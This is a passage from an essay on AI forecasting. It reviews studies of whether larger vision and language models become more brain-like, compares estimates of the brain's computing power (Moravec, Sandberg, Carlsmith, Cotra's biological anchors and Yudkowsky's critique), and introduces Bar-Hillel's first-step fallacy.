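Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the layer's n units, and ŷ is the predicted response of the neuron. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that bring the predictions closest to the recordings. They then predict the neuron's responses to images not used in the fit, and calculate the correlation between these predictions and the recordings. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

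A neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears, so even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation below 1 with the neuron's responses. To allow for this, researchers divide a model's correlation by the highest value possible given the noise. A model with a correlation of 0.4, where the highest possible is 0.8, scores 0.5.

A weighted combination of units is enough to match the neuron, so no single unit has to behave like it. A high score therefore shows that the layer contains the right information in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the network computed it by the same steps as the brain. This makes it weaker evidence than reproducing the brain's mechanism would be.

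### Six hundred vision networks

Many earlier comparisons used networks that different laboratories had trained in different ways, which made it hard to isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training images, down to one per category.

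The recordings came from four areas along the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The early areas, V1 and V2, process simple features such as edges and textures, while the later areas, V4 and IT (the inferotemporal cortex), respond to more complex ones. To compare behaviour, Gokce and Schrimpf gave each network 240 images and measured how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates.

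They then fitted a curve to each kind of score S:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

C is the training computation in FLOP divided by 10¹³. These are scaling laws of the usual form, turned upside down so that they rise towards a ceiling, which is 1 for behaviour and 0.48 for neurons. The formulas give these values:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Similarity to behaviour | Similarity to neurons |
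|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

A thousandfold increase in computation raises the behaviour score by 0.21 but the neural score by only 0.04. This difference in slope matters more than the behaviour score's lower starting point, because the two tests are too different for their levels to be compared.

Progress on behaviour is also slow. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 13 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For the score to reach 0.9, the term 1.4 · C^(−0.06) has to shrink to 0.1, which takes roughly 10³² FLOP, or ten billion times the computation in the table's last row. That estimate is not very reliable, because exponents of 0.055 and 0.065 both round to about 0.06 and, with everything else unchanged, give about 10³⁴ and 10³¹. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that their curves may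 not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Their warning applies to the perfect behaviour score at the end of the curve too, since it is an extrapolation.

Extra computation most improved the networks' similarity to behaviour, followed by their similarity to brain areas IT, V4, V2 and V1, in that order. Training images mattered more than parameters. For the best similarity, ten times the computation should go to about five times as many images and twice the parameters. The neural plateau also appeared in networks trained on unlabelled images, so labelled training is not the cause.

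A year later, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight datasets and four recording methods: electrodes in monkeys, and fMRI, EEG and MEG in people. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow, while EEG and MEG pick up electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. Similarity to the brain again rose with training and then levelled off with all four methods. Publicly available networks left out of the fit, some of them trained at larger scales, followed the same curves.

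One result in the follow-up supports the view that design matters less than size. When training images were scarce, architectures differed sharply, and a network with feedback connections modelled loosely on the visual system did much better than transformers. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook the feedback network. But the architectures were converging on the plateau, so the result is better evidence that they come to resemble one another than that they come to resemble a brain.

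### The models or the measurement

A plateau could mean that larger networks have stopped becoming more brain-like, or that the test can no longer detect further improvement. There is good evidence that the measurement affects at least the height of the plateau. With an ordinary linear map, the scores in the follow-up ranged from about 0.25 on one EEG dataset to 0.80 on one set of monkey recordings. Gokce and colleagues also got their largest gains by fitting the map with more pairs of images and brain responses, without enlarging the networks. As the number of pairs increases, the fitted curves approach a perfect score on four datasets and roughly 0.9 and 0.8 on two others.

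This makes sense, because a map with thousands of weights needs many examples, and the V1 and V2 scores in the 2025 study relied on only 315 images. The ceiling of 0.48 is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the visual system these networks capture. It is less clear that a shortage of examples explains why the curve is flat, because the shortage would have to hide real differences among the largest networks. The gains from extra mapping data don't show this by themselves.

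The choice of layer can also create or remove a trend with size. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) concerns the reverse task of using brain signals to identify which image a person was looking at. When researchers matched the signals to a vision network's final layer, larger networks didn't reliably help. When they used the best intermediate layer, performance improved consistently with size. Layer choice can't explain the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found, since they had already picked a suitable layer for each brain area, but it is a reason for caution about any single report that size does or doesn't matter.

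Other evidence suggests that the limit is in the models. If large trained networks had already reached the highest score the test allows, nothing should score much higher. But according to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), hand-designed filters tuned to the orientation and fineness of patterns predict V1 recordings substantially better than trained networks do. Ordinary training improves a network's predictions only modestly over those of one with random weights. For V2, a version of AlexNet trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images ranked third of 450 models on a public leaderboard. AlexNet is an early network, so a high rank there evidently doesn't require the latest architecture or the largest scale.

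The most informative test is in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. The yardstick was how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. On linear prediction, the best networks equalled or beat that yardstick in almost every visual region, and several networks with different architectures, training data and goals were practically tied. The test is probably too easy, because otherwise these quite different networks would all match the visual cortex about as well as a second human brain does.

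Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. Activity in one person's V1 predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others badly, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce the same profile. If it predicts V1 and much later regions equally well, it probably just contains so many visual features that a linear map can combine them to fit almost any activity. The team ran this test mainly with a different similarity measure, one that compares which pairs of clips produce similar activity. Every network matched human brains less closely than human brains matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did badly on most regions.

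So the measurement probably accounts for much of the plateau's height, but that doesn't mean the networks are more brain-like than their scores suggest. A stricter test made them look less like brains. The measure is also lenient in a way that favours large networks, which was a serious problem in research on language.

### Language models

For language, the published results seem to contradict each other. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used MEG recordings of three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks each, and gave the same text to 22 language models. The Pythia family was especially useful because its eight models share the same training data but range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and their similarity to the brain recordings rose with size.

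A second measure, which concerns the order of processing, also increased with model size. For each of nine layers, the team found the moment after a word began when the layer best matched the brain, then correlated those times with the layers' depth. The correlation was 0.44 in the smallest Pythia model, too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.96 in the largest, where early layers matched early brain responses and deep layers matched later ones. This measure is closer to evidence about mechanism than an ordinary similarity score is, because it concerns the sequence of steps.

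Two months later, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) reported in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* that size stops mattering at about 3 billion parameters. They compared models from three families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, against fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 0.07 lower. Nine people are too few to rule out a small difference between the larger models, but a large difference would probably have shown up.

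These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both fit a curve in which similarity to the brain rises until a few billion parameters and then levels off. Most of the range that Raugel and colleagues studied lies below 3 billion parameters, where Oota and colleagues also found that size matters. Raugel and colleagues also found that the curve flattens among the largest models, and that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion.

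A more damaging objection is that even the rising part may be an artefact. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and larger models use longer lists. The linear map then has more numbers to combine and more chances to find a combination that fits. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested this with untrained models, which have learned nothing about language. On most of their datasets, larger untrained models still predicted the human data better than smaller ones did. Lin and colleagues suspect the same reservoir effect that Brunton and colleagues proposed for the worm brain in the fly's body.

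Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained twin to measure how much training had added. This gain shrank as models grew, significantly so in 14 of 20 comparisons, and on three of the five datasets it reached zero at around a few billion parameters. On the two datasets where they could check, scores were nearly always well below the maximum, which suggests that the gain did not shrink simply because large models had no room left to improve.

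López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) weighed this result against others in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies. Several of the studies found that larger models match brains better, and in one, similarity rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The reviewers concluded that similarity tends to increase with scale and performance, but that neither fully explains it. This seems to slightly overstate the effect of scale, since Lin and colleagues' objection applies to any study that let larger models use longer vectors and had no untrained models for comparison.

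This concern applies less to Raugel and colleagues, who reduced every layer's activity to 50 numbers before comparing it with the brain. They also found that untrained models matched the brain very poorly, so the artefact can't fully explain the similarity, and training does seem to make language models more brain-like. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a different method to hold the number of features constant. They picked the 128 units that respond most strongly to language from each of eight Pythia models. But with this control, model size no longer reliably predicted similarity across five sets of brain recordings.

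### Outgrowing the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues mainly studied how a model's similarity to the brain changes during training. They tested each model at 34 points as it trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The brain recordings came from the language network, a group of regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond strongly to language but little to arithmetic or music. Similarity rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and then stayed level or fell slightly. The pattern was much the same in small and large models.

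Grammar followed a similar course, improving mostly early on. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after similarity had stopped rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the language network mainly handles the structure of language, while other brain regions handle much of what people use language for. If so, similarity to the language network should level off once a model has learned grammar. The plateau doesn't show that larger models have stopped becoming more like other parts of the brain.

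Some evidence suggests that similarity keeps growing elsewhere. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares models with the default mode network, a set of brain regions active in daydreaming and other inward-looking thought. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, similarity rose steadily with size across five Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and also rose across six Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion. The correlation with size was about 0.9 in both families, but five or six models aren't many, and the Qwen result depends heavily on the two largest.

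AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that, on one measure of behaviour, language models became less like people later in training. People read more slowly when a word is hard to anticipate. Early in training, the words that a model predicted badly tended to be those on which people slowed down. This match got worse as models became better than people at predicting the next word, because they could anticipate words that still surprise human readers.

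"Behaviour" in the scale argument can mean either doing a task well or doing it with human timing and human mistakes, and human-level AI requires only the first. In the vision experiments both improved together, probably because the networks were still worse than people at the task and got better by making fewer mistakes that people don't make. In next-word prediction, where models surpassed people, better performance no longer came with closer resemblance to human timing and mistakes.

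### Competence and resemblance

If competence required a brain-like mechanism, any system that kept improving would have to become more brain-like, which would support the extension premise in a different way. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested a closely related idea in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They retrained small language models to be bad at predicting brain activity while preserving their ability to predict words. As a control, they put other models through the same procedure with the brain scans in shuffled order. The models that had lost brain similarity did worse across a set of more than 200 language tests, especially on grammar and meaning.

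They conclude that brain similarity is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that some of the information that predicts activity in language regions is about language, so removing it damages language skills. Any system that handles sentences well, including a brain, has to represent who did what to whom. A model and a brain can share that information and still process it quite differently. The effect was also weak in some of the models, particularly those based on GPT-2.

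Other experiments found that a model can become less competent without becoming much less similar to the brain. Oota and colleagues compressed language models, which often made them worse at handling grammar and discourse but left their brain similarity almost unchanged. Deleting half the weights of a model with 3 billion parameters lowered its similarity score only from 0.924 to 0.907. In vision, Gokce and colleagues trained a transformer directly on brain recordings, which raised its average similarity from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its accuracy at recognising objects from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

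Scale therefore improves what networks can do more reliably than it makes them work like brains. Language models' early resemblance to the brain mostly levels off at sizes that are now modest, and it looks weaker under stricter tests, so a forecaster can't use it to argue that larger models will converge on the mechanisms behind the brain's remaining functions. That removes one possible support for the extension premise but isn't evidence that the premise is false. The Pythia models went on gaining knowledge and reasoning ability after their similarity to the brain's language network had peaked, so a system can evidently acquire more human abilities without becoming more like the brain tissue behind them.

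## Estimating a whole brain's computing power from one part

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate how powerful a computer human-level AI would need, even if they find no brain-like mechanism inside large AI models. The best-known method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, estimates the computing power that job requires, and scales the figure up to the size of the whole brain. This addresses the size premise but takes the extension premise for granted, because it assumes that programs for the rest of the brain are possible and need about as much computing power per unit of tissue.

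### Moravec's calculation

This method produced Hans Moravec's retina estimate, which Nick Bostrom used as his lower figure for the brain's speed. Neuroscientists understood the retina unusually well, and Moravec's own field, robot vision, had programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, and each one signals how the light in one patch of the image differs over space or time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, counted this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

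10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumed efficient programs that do the combined job of groups of about a thousand neurons, so it describes the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's behaviour.

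Moravec checked the figure against chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined moves at a speed Moravec equated to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to a problem as strange as chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the near tie consistent with the estimate. But nobody has measured that efficiency independently. If Moravec had put the brain at 10¹⁶ instructions per second, he would have needed an efficiency of about one in 3,000, which sounds almost as plausible. The chess comparison therefore adds little support for his figure, because it could fit almost any estimate.

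### Whether the retina is a fair sample

Moravec began scaling by volume after making two earlier estimates, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

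The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments on it, with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether computing power was what held AI back. Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's figure. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised, rather uniform tissue that has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex, he noted, is a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power.

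Sandberg also preferred to compare neuron counts. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, so the multiplier is 1,000 to 10,000 rather than 100,000. He wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be 10 to 100 times too small, but the smaller multiplier gives 10¹² to 10¹³, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

A separate estimate by Sandberg was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal requires one instruction, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

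Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had had convincing programs to compare it with. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that two small neurons need about as many of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." He conceded that his estimate of 10¹⁴ could be wrong in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, the retina may have evolved to do more computation per unit of volume than average brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. Or tissue that doesn't have to be transparent may have evolved better designs, which would make it too low.

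Moravec gave a similar answer to Paul Hughes, who suggested that microtubules, tiny tubes inside each neuron, also compute and would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his method already covers every mechanism inside the cells, because he had estimated the computing needed to match the retina's output rather than to simulate its parts. He added that this answer would fail only if the retina produced results that nobody yet suspected.

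Moravec's estimate covers only the retina's detection of edges and motion. The retina can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting, as Joseph Carlsmith notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimates that neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells would use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He is very unsure of this estimate, and such networks may use far more computation than the task requires. Still, the computation needed to reproduce a function clearly depends on how much of that function is reproduced.

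The multiplier from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. Carlsmith finds that it could be from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applying that range to Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, and applying it to the estimates from network models gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

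The cortex may do a different kind of work from the retina, and no choice of multiplier corrects for that. The retina is more specialised and changes less with experience, so an estimate based on its filtering may leave out much of the computation needed for learning. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), also raises a possible selection effect. Moravec used the retina because engineers could already imitate what he took to be its job. If other parts have been harder to imitate because they do something more complicated, the parts with known computing requirements are the ones that need less computation. Carlsmith suggests a less worrying explanation, that researchers can identify and measure inputs and outputs more easily near the senses and muscles than deep in the cortex. Both explanations could be partly true.

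One can avoid some of these problems by starting with a piece of cortex instead. Carlsmith took an image classifier that uses 10⁹ FLOP per image and ran it, on paper, at the ten images a second that people can recognise. That comes to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. He then guessed that the network would need 100 times more computation to classify images as well as people do, and that this task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. The result is

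10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Using other guesses, Carlsmith got estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The sample is more representative of the whole brain than the retina is, but he calls these guesses "very made-up".

### Adding up the neurons

Carlsmith puts more weight on estimating the signals across all the brain's synapses than on scaling up from a sample. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

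Software that imitates the brain must also compute when each neuron fires, and the computing power this takes depends heavily on the model of the neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple units of today's AI networks would need about 10¹³ FLOP per second, and a standard biophysical model of a neuron's electrical activity would need about 10¹⁷. The artificial network that neuroscientists trained to imitate a single cortical neuron uses about 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 10²¹ FLOP per second for a whole brain. Neuroscientists disagree on how much of this detail matters to what a brain can do.

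In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. Grace (2015) reports their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible: 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that includes the cells' electrical properties, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism.

| Source | Method | Operations per second |
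|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Links between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image classifier, scaled up from visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
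| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, three levels of detail | 10¹⁸, 10²², 10²⁵ |

Some of these figures count instructions and others count FLOP, but the difference is small on this scale. Grace converts Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP.

The spread is less alarming than it looks, because the estimates aren't all of the same quantity. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate the brain's structure, while Moravec estimated what it takes to reproduce its behaviour. An argument based on the success of ordinary AI software should use estimates of Moravec's kind. Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to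 him may have leaned towards low figures.

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a bridge. If the only bridge in town contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Likewise, a brain estimate gives an amount of computing power that is enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. His favoured figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second seems to support the size premise for running a human-level system. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so on this estimate ten of them would have matched the brain, provided they also had enough memory and could move data fast enough.

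Computing power alone doesn't provide the software, though. It does not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does.

### Running a brain-sized system and training one

Training a network takes much more computation than using it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image network that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A machine just fast enough to run it at ten pictures a second would have needed about three years to train it. Moravec had expected something like this, and imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, doing the learning once for all the copies.

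The obvious biological counterpart to training is growing up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. Ajeya Cotra was a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, and with his central figure for the brain the sum is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of this lifetime figure. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure.

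Whether AI training has used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime depends on the estimate for the brain. If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²² FLOP, which GPT-3's training already exceeded. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times that. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure, a lifetime comes to 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any known training run has used.

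Grace explained in 2015 that if computers passed the point of having enough hardware to run a brain without much happening, people could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important. The same reasoning works for training. Human-level AI did not appear as soon as training runs reached 10²⁴ FLOP, so either the brain does much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second or the training methods of the time got less out of each FLOP than a child's brain does.

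That is evidence against the view that a lifetime's worth of computation would be enough by itself, but not against the scale argument as a whole, which requires only that some finite, reachable amount be enough. AI systems did become far more capable in the years when that amount was passed, and some forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, have defended the lifetime figure as a meaningful milestone.

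One reason for the shortfall is that AI models learn from their data much less efficiently than people do. Cotra calculated that GPT-3's training text would take about 100 billion seconds to read at human speed, or 100 lifetimes. Training still used only a tenth of a lifetime's computation because the model was small, using about 10¹² FLOP for each second's worth of text, compared with 10¹⁵ for a brain. A baby may also start with abilities supplied by evolution, such as a feel for faces, the structure of language, or how objects move. The lifetime figure leaves out any computation needed to produce that head start.

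### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but the two are similar enough for her method to apply to both. She assumed training would use the algorithms of 2020, and compared the computation it would need with several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

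For the lifetime anchor, she raised the median about a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, partly because AI models need far more data than people and partly because human products tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She still gave this anchor only a 5 percent chance of being the right one. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have spent the necessary $30 million to $1 billion already.

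Most of her confidence went to three anchors based on neural networks, which follow the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K · Pᵅ

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K · Pᵅ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, where α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for a skill like carrying out a long project.

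Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. She set P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, roughly the number of synapses in a brain. She was most uncertain about the horizon, which she thought could plausibly be anything from a second to several years, so her median estimates ranged from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Dividing the lower figure by F gives 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or a million human lifetimes.

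The genome anchor kept the brain-like speed and the long horizon but assumed only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra gave it a weight of 10 percent. Such a network would do millions of operations per parameter, and nobody knew how to build one.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra took the typical animal over that time to be something like a tiny worm, with 10²¹ alive at once and each doing 10⁴ FLOP per second. The total is

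10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She thought it about 90 percent likely that this amount or less would suffice.

She combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. The essay *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Whether the brain says anything about an unknown design

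Some readers thought the whole approach was a mistake, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his argument as a series of imagined conversations, first with Moravec and finally with Open Philanthropy. He holds that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph, and Yudkowsky thinks they can learn next to nothing about the other two from a biological figure.

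Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He says that they use computation in completely different ways too, and that people take the comparison of computing power seriously only because they know so little about how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

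He also expects brain-based estimates to be too high. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to run an enormous number of slow steps in parallel. A fast chip can reproduce these by doing them one after another, but slow parts can't always reproduce a long chain of fast steps. A designer with enough knowledge could exploit this difference, and such knowledge mostly accumulates. Researchers will therefore tend to find methods that need less computing power than any a forecaster can describe in advance.

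In 1998, Hanson challenged Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware, which came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson argued that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly faster machines, but maintained that computing power was what limited progress at the time. Machine learning has since blurred Hanson's distinction. As Carlsmith observes, training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write, so more computation can partly make up for a lack of knowledge.

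Defenders of Cotra's method had a good answer to the comparison with watts. Computation is relevant because AI performance has risen systematically with it. If performance had instead risen with power consumption, and machines had started to act like insects at about the wattage of an insect, the brain's 20 watts would be relevant too. The choice of which resource to compare is partly empirical, and this evidence favors computation.

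They also answered that the anchors are better read as rough upper bounds than as predictions. If one known route to transformative AI takes N FLOP, discovering a route that takes less only brings the date forward. Yudkowsky's point about accumulating knowledge is then a reason to treat N as an upper bound, not to dismiss it. But N is an upper bound only if the known route does lead to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted this, and suspected that an enlarged GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This disagreement is about the extension premise, so measuring the brain's speed can't settle it.

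By 2026 there was some evidence on both sides. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, and that progress since 2020 has come from using more computation and using it more efficiently. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Alexander says that AI systems could by then do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. GPT-style models evidently did not stop improving just past GPT-3, although they also gained new training methods.

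Cotra's large error was in the efficiency of algorithms. She assumed it improved by about 30 percent a year, based mostly on a single paper about image recognition, while Alexander uses an estimate of threefold a year. This term represents human knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. He had also objected that her rate had absurd implications, such as that the methods of 2006 could match the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times the computation. He was right to expect transformative AI sooner than her median, though so far for a different reason from the one he stressed.

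Putting the faster rate into a later version of Cotra's model moves the forecast to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but those expectations could be wrong, so the match doesn't confirm the anchors. The faster rate also allows a rough test of the lifetime anchor, the lowest one. Five years of threefold improvement a year multiply the value of each FLOP by about 240, so a training run the size of Grok 4's in 2025 was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 100 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her lowest neural-network median. Economic growth of 30 percent a year has not followed, which counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, though an economy can take years to respond to a new technology.

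## Whether early success predicts final success

The scale argument is an inference from something AI has done to something it hasn't done yet. Nooses concluded that because software had reproduced some aspect of human reasoning, the rest would follow. Critics of AI have objected to inferences like this since the 1960s, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, called them the fallacy of the first step.

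### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, organised the first international conference on it in 1952. By the end of the decade he had given up on the field's main goal. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he argued that computers could not translate well without human help.

According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he later concluded more generally that when a machine first manages a task, but does it badly, most of the work needed to do it well usually still lies ahead. People who see a computer do something new, even badly, tend to assume that patience and a bit more engineering will fix the remaining problems.

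Bar-Hillel's example was chess. A program that plays the first six or seven moves well may still play the rest badly. He planned to use this example at a conference in October 1967, but the day before his talk, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, described a chess program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt that, he claimed, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It made its opening moves by the book, each within about a second. On the tenth move, Bar-Hillel deliberately played a move experts wouldn't recommend. The program calculated for a minute and a half and then made a terrible blunder.

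A program can play standard openings from a stored list, but no list covers every position that an odd tenth move might produce. After such a move, the program has to work out its own replies, so good opening play is weak evidence of how well it will play later in the game. But the blunder was also a poor guide to how well later programs would play, since Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later.

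The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made Bar-Hillel's idea central to his criticism of AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his 2012 definition. By this definition, people commit the fallacy when they believe that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" towards its goal from the start, and therefore treat even trivial improvements as progress. Early success doesn't rule out an obstacle further on that nobody has noticed.

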